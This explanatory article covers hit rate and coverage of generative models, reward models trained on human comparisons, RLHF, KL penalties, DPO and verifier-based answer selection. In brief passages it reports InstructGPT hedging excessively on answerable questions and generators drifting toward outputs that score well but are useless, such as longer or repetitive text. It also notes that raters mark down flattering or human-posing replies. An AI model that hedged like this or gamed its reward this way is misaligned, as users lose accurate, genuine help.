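# Reward models and the hit rate of generative models

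## Why a generator can need many attempts for one useful output

A generative model, or *generator*, is a program trained on many examples to produce new text, images, code or other material. A reward model is a second model that scores those outputs. Developers use reward models because a generator may produce good output only occasionally. For example, one summary in five might be accurate, or one proof in a thousand correct. Developers can use the scores to pick the best result from many attempts, or to train the generator further so that it produces good results more often. Much of the usefulness of ChatGPT and most other chat assistants comes from this technique.

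A language model is a generator that writes text one token at a time rather than retrieving stored answers. A token is a word or part of a word. For a given prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the text ends. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over everything it could produce for that prompt, and each attempt is one draw from it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes a reasoning model in this way, as a distribution over possible attempts (RLVR is training on rewards that come from checking answers). In reinforcement learning, which trains systems on rewards, the generator is usually called the *policy*.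 Image generators typically start from random noise, and they also return a different picture on each run.

The randomness is visible in test results. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of models by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro went through 48 very hard maths problems twice. It solved six each time, yet the two runs together covered eight problems, so on each run it found two answers that it missed on the other. (The software around the model differed between the runs, which may explain part of this.)

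### Hit rate and coverage

The *hit rate* of a generator on a problem is the probability p that a single attempt is correct or acceptable. Researchers also write it pass@1. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the link between them in a few lines. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds:

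coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a hit rate of 1% (p = 0.01), the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so coverage is about 63%. Coverage falls short of 100% because some batches of 100 contain two or three successes and others contain none. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 300 attempts. For any small p, 1/p attempts give roughly 63% coverage and 3/p attempts give roughly 95%.

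To measure coverage, researchers usually draw n attempts once, instead of drawing many batches of k. They count the c correct attempts and calculate the share of all possible batches of k that would contain none of them. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the standard estimate, which Zhou writes as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

Coverage helps a user only if something can tell which of the k attempts is correct. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether an output is correct. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), verifiers include unit tests (small programs that check what a piece of code does), majority votes among the attempts, language models used as judges, and reward models. A *reward model* is a verifier trained, usually on records of which of two outputs people judged better, until its scores predict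 such judgements. Comparing an output with a known answer leaves little room for error, but a reward model only estimates correctness, so some wrong answers will get high scores. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls identifying a right answer, rather than producing one, the real bottleneck in repeated sampling.

### Where a low hit rate comes from

One cause is that a generator first learns to imitate data, including its mistakes. A generator trained only this way, with no training on a reward, is called a *base model*. For text, this training raises the probability of whatever token came next in the training documents, whether the document is a careful proof or botched homework. If one in ten answers on a forum is right, even a perfect imitator of that forum has a hit rate of only 10%.

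Small errors also compound. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the generator gets each one right 98% of the time. If every step must be right and the errors are independent, the whole solution is right with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. At 200 steps, the probability is below 2%. Raising per-step accuracy to 99.9% would give about 90% over the original 100 steps, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the success rate on long tasks. A model that gets nearly every step right can therefore still fail on most long solutions, although this calculation underestimates the success rate of a generator that can notice a mistake and go back.

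The prompt can also make a generator need more attempts. A base model given only an exam question may continue with a second question, since exam papers look like that. The model may be able to answer the question even though the prompt didn't elicit an answer. The title of *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), an experiment on a model with one billion parameters, shows how much the wording can matter.

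Finally, some tasks are beyond the model. If p is zero, coverage is zero at every k, and a p of one in a billion is no different in practice. Zhou counts a problem as out of reach if 256 attempts give at most a 40% chance of success, which means a hit rate of about 0.2% or less. Problems with a hit rate between that level and 10% form what Zhou calls the boundary, where a single attempt nearly always fails but repeated attempts will probably produce an answer. Zhou notes that these cut-offs are conventions, but the distinction is real enough, and the out-of-reach group can be large for a given model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, after 32 runs of GPT-5 on the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch ruled out the possibility that 100 more attempts would solve many more problems. Such a limit applies only to the model tested, and GPT-5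 has since had several successors.

### Why an average hit rate misleads

The coverage formula applies to one problem at a time. Test results are normally averaged over many problems, and putting that average into the formula can give the wrong coverage. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives an example. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts per problem, A's coverage is 99.9% and B's is still 50%.

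Real models fall between A and B, and often close to B. Iyengar analysed public data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. On average, the model solves a problem in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would give 96% coverage. Using the hit rate Iyengar measured for each problem, coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

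A rough calculation shows how much of the gap those 44 problems explain. If their hit rate were zero and the successes were shared equally among the other 84, each of the 84 would have a hit rate of about 41%. Ten attempts would then solve nearly all of the 84, and coverage over the full set would be about 65%. The 44 problems therefore explain most of the drop from 96% to 61%, and uneven hit rates among the 84 could account for the rest. Most of the 44 are still solved eventually, since coverage climbs to 98% over the 10,000 attempts per problem in the data.

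Bay and Yearick prove that whenever hit rates differ between problems, using the average hit rate in the formula overstates the coverage of two or more attempts. This is because repeated successes on the same easy problem don't increase coverage. A tenth attempt adds practically nothing on a problem that the model solves nine times in ten, or on one that is nearly impossible.

Hard problems also change how quickly the failure rate falls with more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 MATH problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, so every further attempt reduced it by the same proportion. Averaged over all the problems, it fell as a power law, so every doubling of the number of attempts reduced it by the same proportion. (Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to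 the failure rate once success is common.) They show that a small fraction of problems with tiny hit rates is enough to cause this slowdown, because only those problems are left once the easy ones are solved.

The same slowdown appears in programming. *UniCode* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 66.1% of a set of coding problems at the first attempt, 73.6% within two and 83.5% within eight, with no further gain from attempts nine and ten. If the problems had been equally hard, two attempts would have solved about 88%. Difficulty seems to be uneven in office work too. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise problems in knowledge work without a hint. Of its 223 tasks, 110 were solved by none of the top eight models and only two by all eight. These figures compare different models rather than repeated attempts by one, so they aren't hit rates, but they suggest that a typical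 average on such work combines tasks a model almost always solves with tasks it almost never solves.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares versions of a harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, on 300 questions with 128 runs per question. Hit rate and coverage generally rose and fell together, but the version with the best estimated hit rate did not have the best coverage. A harness can raise the average hit rate by helping the model solve the same tasks more reliably, without enabling it to solve any new ones.

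### The same problem at the frontier

Better models still have low hit rates on harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. A system has to write a proof or a disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the verifier is about as reliable as any. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

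The 3% is the share of problems solved, not the success rate of attempts at a typical problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that, in Epoch's further attempts with the same model, Astra solved problem 74 in six out of six attempts and problem 126 in four out of four. It solved problem 1 in two out of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them. In total, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, all on the same five problems. These results mostly fit Model B, though the three problems that Astra solved in only some attempts are closer to Model A.

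These results warrant some caution because the further attempts varied in budget and set-up, and few problems had more than a handful of tries. A problem with a true hit rate of one in ten would remain unsolved after three attempts 73% of the time, so Astra may well be able to solve some of the 56. Finding out would be expensive, since the whole exercise cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

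A hit rate depends on the budget for each attempt as well as on the generator and the task. A single run at an Erdős problem can last a day or more, and the model can draft, check and revise along the way, so a bigger budget may raise the hit rate by itself. Adamczewski and Bloom accidentally metered Astra at the lower prices of an older model, which let each unsuccessful attempt run to between $545 and $572. Within that larger allowance Astra also disproved problem 1, at a cost of $405, but they excluded the result from the score. With an official budget of $500, the headline score would have been three problems instead of two.

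The choice of task makes the largest difference. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and expert reviewers judged that it had answered seven correctly. Those problems were easier in that somebody had already found a short solution to each, and the answers did not have to be in Lean.

The public tends to overestimate hit rates because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in general, in which one to two percent of attempts had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 benchmark problems had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. That is remarkable progress,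 but the hit rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

### Two uses of a score

If a verifier or reward model separates good outputs from bad ones reasonably well, its score can be used to choose among several answers from the generator and as the reward in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* uses the same verifier for both purposes.

In *best-of-N*, the system draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. If the hit rate is 1%, the verifier is perfect and N = 100, the user receives a correct answer 63% of the time. Selecting an output doesn't change the generator, so the system needs another 100 attempts for each new question to maintain that rate.

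Training changes the distribution itself. The developer lets the generator produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. If this works, the hit rate rises and one attempt does the work of many. The usual measure of how far the generator has moved is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For an output y of the trained generator, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the outputs that the trained generator produces:

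KL = average of log [ new probability of y / old probability of y ]

The KL divergence is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as outputs that the original generator rarely produced become more common. Nobody can list every possible text, so researchers estimate the divergence token by token on a sample, as Zhou does. If training removed every wrong output from the earlier generator with a hit rate of 1% and kept the correct ones in their old proportions, each correct output would become 100 times as probable, and the KL divergence would be the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, because a generator that drifts far from its starting point may produce outputs that score well but are useless.

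## Summaries and instructions: training a reward model on human comparisons

A computer can't check whether a summary is good the way it can check a proof in Lean. For tasks like this, developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then use its scores to train the generator. Researchers call this process *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Two OpenAI studies established the approach. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to written requests of almost every kind, producing the InstructGPT models. Later in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way.

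### Collecting the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues began with 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, and trained a generator to imitate those summaries. They point out that imitation copies people's bad summaries and doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym.

They therefore hired people through a freelancing platform and two data-labelling companies to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. Before seeing the post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you have read the post. The labeller then recorded, on a nine-point scale, which summary was better and how sure they were. The finished dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

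Some of these choices were hard. In one post, a woman described her trouble organising her bridal party and her anxiety about shopping for wedding dresses without her mother. One summary covered both topics but claimed she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second.

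Across the training data, two labellers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, 73% of the time, on a subset they labelled. A majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers more often than a single labeller did (77% against 72%). Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one judgement for most pairs, because they preferred many noisy comparisons to fewer, more reliable ones.

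Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers instead of comparing just two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The 33,207 prompts in the training set therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties.

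Getting comparisons this way takes little labeling effort, but those from a single ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

The judgements depend on who the labellers are and what instructions they follow. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have matched the model to the preferences of these contractors, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and, indirectly,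 of OpenAI's customers.

### Turning choices into scores

A comparison shows which output won, but not how good either output was. Both studies extract scores from comparisons with a formula that statisticians call the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every output a positive strength s, and assumes that output A beats output B with probability

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An output that is three times as strong as another therefore wins three comparisons out of four. Since a neural network can produce negative numbers as well as positive ones, the reward model outputs the logarithm of the strength, r = log s. Replacing s with e^r and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

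P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will choose A, and if A's score is higher by 3, it predicts 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign makes smaller values better. Each comparison then contributes

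loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives two summaries scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 means a predicted 82% chance that a person will prefer the first summary. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70. A model that always predicted an even split would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

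After each batch of comparisons, the training software adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss, which tends to raise the scores of chosen outputs and lower those of rejected ones. The strength of this push on the scores equals the probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make. In the example, it is 0.18 if the person chooses the output the model scored higher and 0.82 if they choose the other, so the less expected choice pushes the scores about 4.5 times as hard.

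If 73% of people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 73%, which corresponds to a lead of 1. A large lead means that nearly everyone would choose A, but A may be only slightly better. For example, if two summaries were identical except for one obvious typo, the clean version might win almost every time.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Both studies set the zero point by shifting the scores until human-written outputs average 0. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons provide no direct evidence about whether a score of 1 means the same quality on different prompts. The scores can therefore rank the candidates without showing whether the best one is acceptable.

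The reward model is usually a modified language model. Stiennon and colleagues took the generator they had trained to imitate summaries and added a final layer that outputs one number for the whole summary. The reward model starts with the generator's knowledge of language and only has to learn how to judge summaries. In the InstructGPT study, one reward model with 6 billion parameters was enough to train generators with up to 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters but found its training less stable.

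### How often the reward models agreed with people

Developers test a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen and count how often it gives the higher score to the output the person chose. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labellers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the tastes of particular individuals, though all the labellers worked under the same instructions.

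A reward model with an accuracy of about 70% agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. In the summary study, the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched a labeller's choice on 70.8% of pairs written by the smaller imitation-trained generator. Two labellers matched each other on 68.6% of such pairs, a difference within the margins of error.

However, agreement between people isn't a strict ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. If every pair splits opinion 84 to 16, two people will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a single person 84% of the time. If instead some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, and people still agree 73% of the time, no model can do better than 73%. A perfect reward model would probably score somewhere between 73% and 84%, so the models in both studies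 may still have had room to improve.

Reward models become more accurate with more data and more parameters, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. If this trend continued, ten times as many comparisons would raise accuracy by less than four points.

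When a reward model is used to train a generator, its random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of outputs. But if it always overrates the same feature, training will keep making that feature more common.

Stiennon and colleagues looked for consistent errors by asking people to make small improvements to existing summaries. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model had learned to give longer summaries higher scores, which was often right, but it sometimes did so even when the shorter one was better. It also often scored repetitive text too highly. Given a post's title and the same title written twice, it scored the single title higher only 58% of the time. But when a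 summary had swapped the people in the story, it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

### Which pairs people compare

The accuracy of a reward model also depends on which outputs the developers choose to compare. About 12,800 of the comparisons in the summary study paired a summary by an early imitation-trained generator with one written by a person, and about 11,300 paired two summaries by that generator. About 8,700 more paired two summaries by the same reward-trained generator. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for this mixture and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

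People agree more often on which output is better when the outputs are very different. Labellers and researchers agreed in up to about 85% of cases when comparing a rough machine summary with a human one, but only in about 65% of the hardest cases, where both summaries came from the same reward-trained generator. Hard pairs are still useful because a reward model trained only on easy ones would learn to recognise bad summaries but might be unable to choose between two decent ones, which it has to do once training has improved the generator.

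The measurements support this concern. The larger reward model matched labellers' choices on 69.7% of pairs from the imitation-trained generator of its own size, but on only 62.3% of pairs from that generator after reward training. Labellers agreed with each other on only about 60% of the later pairs, so the greater similarity between summaries explains much of the drop. Difficult comparisons were still useful in training. The reward model became less accurate when Stiennon and colleagues left out the ones labellers were unsure about.

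For the same reason, developers often collect comparisons in rounds. They train a reward model and a generator, ask people to compare the new generator's outputs, and train both again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this cycle too, although most of their comparisons came from generators that had learned only from demonstrations.

### Training the generator

Once the reward model is trained, its parameters stay fixed while the generator trains. In both studies, the generator had already learned to imitate human-written examples. The training then repeats four steps.

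1. The generator receives a prompt and writes a response, drawing tokens at random as usual.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the complete response and returns one score.
3. The software subtracts the penalty for moving away from the starting generator, β × log [new probability of the response / old probability of the response], where the weight β sets how strict it is.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the generator's parameters. If a response did better than expected, its tokens become more probable, and if it did worse, they become less probable.

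Another network, the value function, provides the expectation in the last step by estimating the reward while the response is still incomplete. PPO also limits how much the generator can change in response to one batch, because a few lucky scores could otherwise push it in a bad direction. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 256,000 responses in batches of 512. They had about 31,000 prompts, so the generator attempted each one roughly eight times.

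The penalty in step 3, averaged over many responses, is β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. If training makes a response 1,000 times as probable, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35 points. Their larger generator had a final KL divergence of 14, so its penalty averaged 0.7 points per summary. They use the penalty to discourage the generator from writing nearly the same thing every time and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model learned to judge. When they weakened the penalty too far, labellers found the summaries worse even though the predicted quality kept rising.

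Reward training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. InstructGPT at first scored worse than the original model on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Increasing β didn't fully fix this. Ouyang and colleagues had more success mixing in next-token training on the original model's training text.

Training the largest InstructGPT model on the reward took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, its base model. Human time was a larger obstacle for the summary study, whose comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling.

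### How much the outputs improved

In the summary study, labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries from a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation 43% of the time. Both models had trained on the same human summaries, so this is good evidence that the reward training caused the improvement.

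The 6.7-billion-parameter generator did better still, although some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries. Correcting statistically for length lowered the rate at which labellers preferred its summaries to the human ones by roughly five points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

A win rate isn't a hit rate, because a summary can beat a poor alternative without being good. Stiennon and colleagues also asked labellers to rate the summaries from 1 to 7. If only a perfect 7 counts as a success, reward training raised the hit rate of the larger generator from 20% to 45%, while the human authors managed 23%. (These are averages over many posts with one summary each, and the software always took the most probable token, so they don't show how often repeated attempts at one post would succeed.)

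Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples of how to follow instructions.

GPT-3 was trained on neither human demonstrations nor a reward, so those figures measure the combined effect of both stages. To isolate the reward stage, InstructGPT must be compared with a 175-billion-parameter model that went through only the demonstration stage. InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time. Labellers who hadn't contributed any training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't simply learned the preferences of the labellers who trained it.

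Some of the improvement was in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. However, InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility and the reward model had picked this up.

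### How far a reward can raise the hit rate

The penalty makes it possible to calculate the best result that training could achieve. Take a single prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting generator writes output y, and let π(y) be the probability after training. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

average over π of [ r(y) − β log ( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

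The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β). The expression then becomes

−β × average over π of log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to the denominator. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible generator is therefore

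π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to" and is used because the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The ideal training multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with that output's score. A smaller β makes the factor larger.

Now suppose that all acceptable outputs have the same score, all others score 5β lower, and the starting generator has a hit rate of 1 in 100. Training multiplies the weight of the acceptable outputs by e^5, or about 148, relative to the rest. Their weight rises from 1 to 148, while the weight of the other outputs remains 99. The new hit rate is 148/(148 + 99), or about 60%.

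The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Hit rate before training | After, if acceptable outputs score 5β higher | After, if they score 10β higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward that makes a generator with a 1% hit rate fairly reliable still leaves one with a hit rate of 1 in 10,000 failing more than 98% of the time. No reward can help a generator with a hit rate of zero, because multiplying zero gives zero.

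The hit rate in the example stops at 60% because raising it further would increase the penalty more than the average reward. Raising it to 100% would add 2β to the average reward, but the KL divergence would rise from about 2.1 to 4.6, so the penalty would grow by about 2.5β.

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, so a lead of 5β is only 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose an output with that lead 52.5% of the time. At the ideal optimum, even this slight preference would multiply the odds of success by 148. The odds of a feature that the reward model overrates by 0.1 points would rise by the same factor. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of responses, so the generator probably never gets close to the optimum.

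The formula describes the ideal result for a single prompt, but a real generator uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one task can help or harm it on another. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in other languages and to answer questions about computer code, although over 96% of the training data was in English and code was rare. On such prompts, the hit rate may rise more than the generator's successes on them would explain. The losses on reading comprehension and translation show the opposite effect.

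In real training, the generator also learns only from the responses it produces. If a good answer comes up once in 10,000 attempts and the generator attempts the prompt eight times, it will almost certainly not receive the higher reward. Any improvement on that prompt then has to come from what it learns on easier prompts.

### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without training a reward model first. It uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If π* is the best generator for a reward r, then r(y) must equal β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. The developer can therefore replace the scores with these logarithms and train the generator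 itself on the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Minimising this loss makes the chosen answer more probable, relative to the starting generator, than the rejected one. With unlimited data, and if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly, the result is the same optimum that RLHF aims for. DPO is simpler because the generator doesn't have to write new responses during training and there is no value function to train. However, the generator learns only from the pairs already in the dataset, and its own outputs may become less like them as it improves.

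DPO still produces a reward model of a kind, since the logarithms can serve as scores. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, therefore tests generators trained with DPO alongside ordinary reward models.

### Human ratings and reward-model tests today

OpenAI still pays people to judge its models' answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies. According to the instructions, an excellent reply addresses the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a clear and suitably warm style. Contractors also mark down flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

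This closely resembles the work of the InstructGPT contractors, but OpenAI might use the ratings to train a reward model, to train with a method like DPO, or only to measure whether a new version is better than the last.

The work also has some of the same weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a summary of the 404 Media report, adds that one reviewer found that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. If the guidelines change halfway through, a reward model trained on the ratings would have to predict ratings based on two different standards. Project Lily's reviewers also flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts. A reward model trained only on their ratings could learn to recognise a helpful tone much better than a correct answer, so OpenAI presumably relies on other checks for accuracy.

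Accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. *RewardBench* consists of prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected answer, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to produce worse generators when used in training. One possible explanation is that the benchmark counts all errors equally. A reward model that makes random mistakes can have the same accuracy as one that always favours long answers, but the second will do more damage in training.

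Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with *RewardBench 2*, a harder test built on new prompts from people. It contains 1,865 cases in six categories: factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, each case has one good answer and three worse ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench, and their scores correlate strongly with how useful they are in practice. In June 2026, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the test to evaluate language models as judges.

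Some of the 20-point drop may come from this format. Random guessing finds the best of four answers 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair. A reward model that judges each pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would rank the best answer above all three others about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Finding one correct answer among hundreds is harder still.

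## Maths problems: choosing one answer from hundreds or thousands

Developers can train a reward model for maths without asking people which answer they prefer, because when a problem has a known answer, a computer can check the last line of a solution and label it right or wrong. But users bring problems that have no answer key, and a system that has written 100 solutions to one of them needs another way to choose the best. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward model trained at OpenAI to make that choice.

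GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems written by hired workers, with 1,000 kept for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. One problem is to work out how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kg a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kg a day each. The correct answer is 147 kg. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, trained to imitate the written solutions, added 5 × 7 and 2 × 7 and answered 49.

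Imitation alone was a slow way to fix such mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, over 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

Cobbe and colleagues trained their reward model, which they call a verifier, in three steps.

1. They trained the generator to imitate the human solutions, going through the 7,500 training problems twice.
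2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and software labelled every solution by comparing its final answer with the key.
3. They trained the verifier to predict the labels.

The second step produced 750,000 labelled solutions with no further human work, over ten times the number of comparisons in OpenAI's summary study. Some of the labels are misleading, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

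The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, with an extra output that estimates the probability that the solution is right. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the label, which is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. An estimate of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 if the solution is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The verifier's score is meant to be a probability, so it can be interpreted on its own, whereas Bradley–Terry scores only compare answers to the same prompt. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this kind of verifier an *outcome-supervised reward model*, since its labels depend only on the outcome.

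The verifier makes an estimate after every token. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a version that judged only the complete solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token version overtook it. They suspect that judging every token pushes the verifier to learn what good reasoning looks like rather than memorise the final answers.

The developers stopped training the generator after two passes over the training data for a similar reason. With more passes, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked early and then dropped sharply. The generator had become overconfident, and its attempts covered fewer approaches. A verifier can only choose from the solutions the generator produces, so the developers accepted lower single-attempt accuracy to keep those solutions varied.

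### The gain from 100 attempts and the loss beyond 400

On each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. With the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter generator that answered once. Adding the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

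Writing and scoring 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the 175-billion-parameter model, if computation grows in proportion to parameters. The verifier also needed a lot of training data. When Cobbe and colleagues trained on only a small part of GSM8K, choosing with a verifier was no better than answering once.

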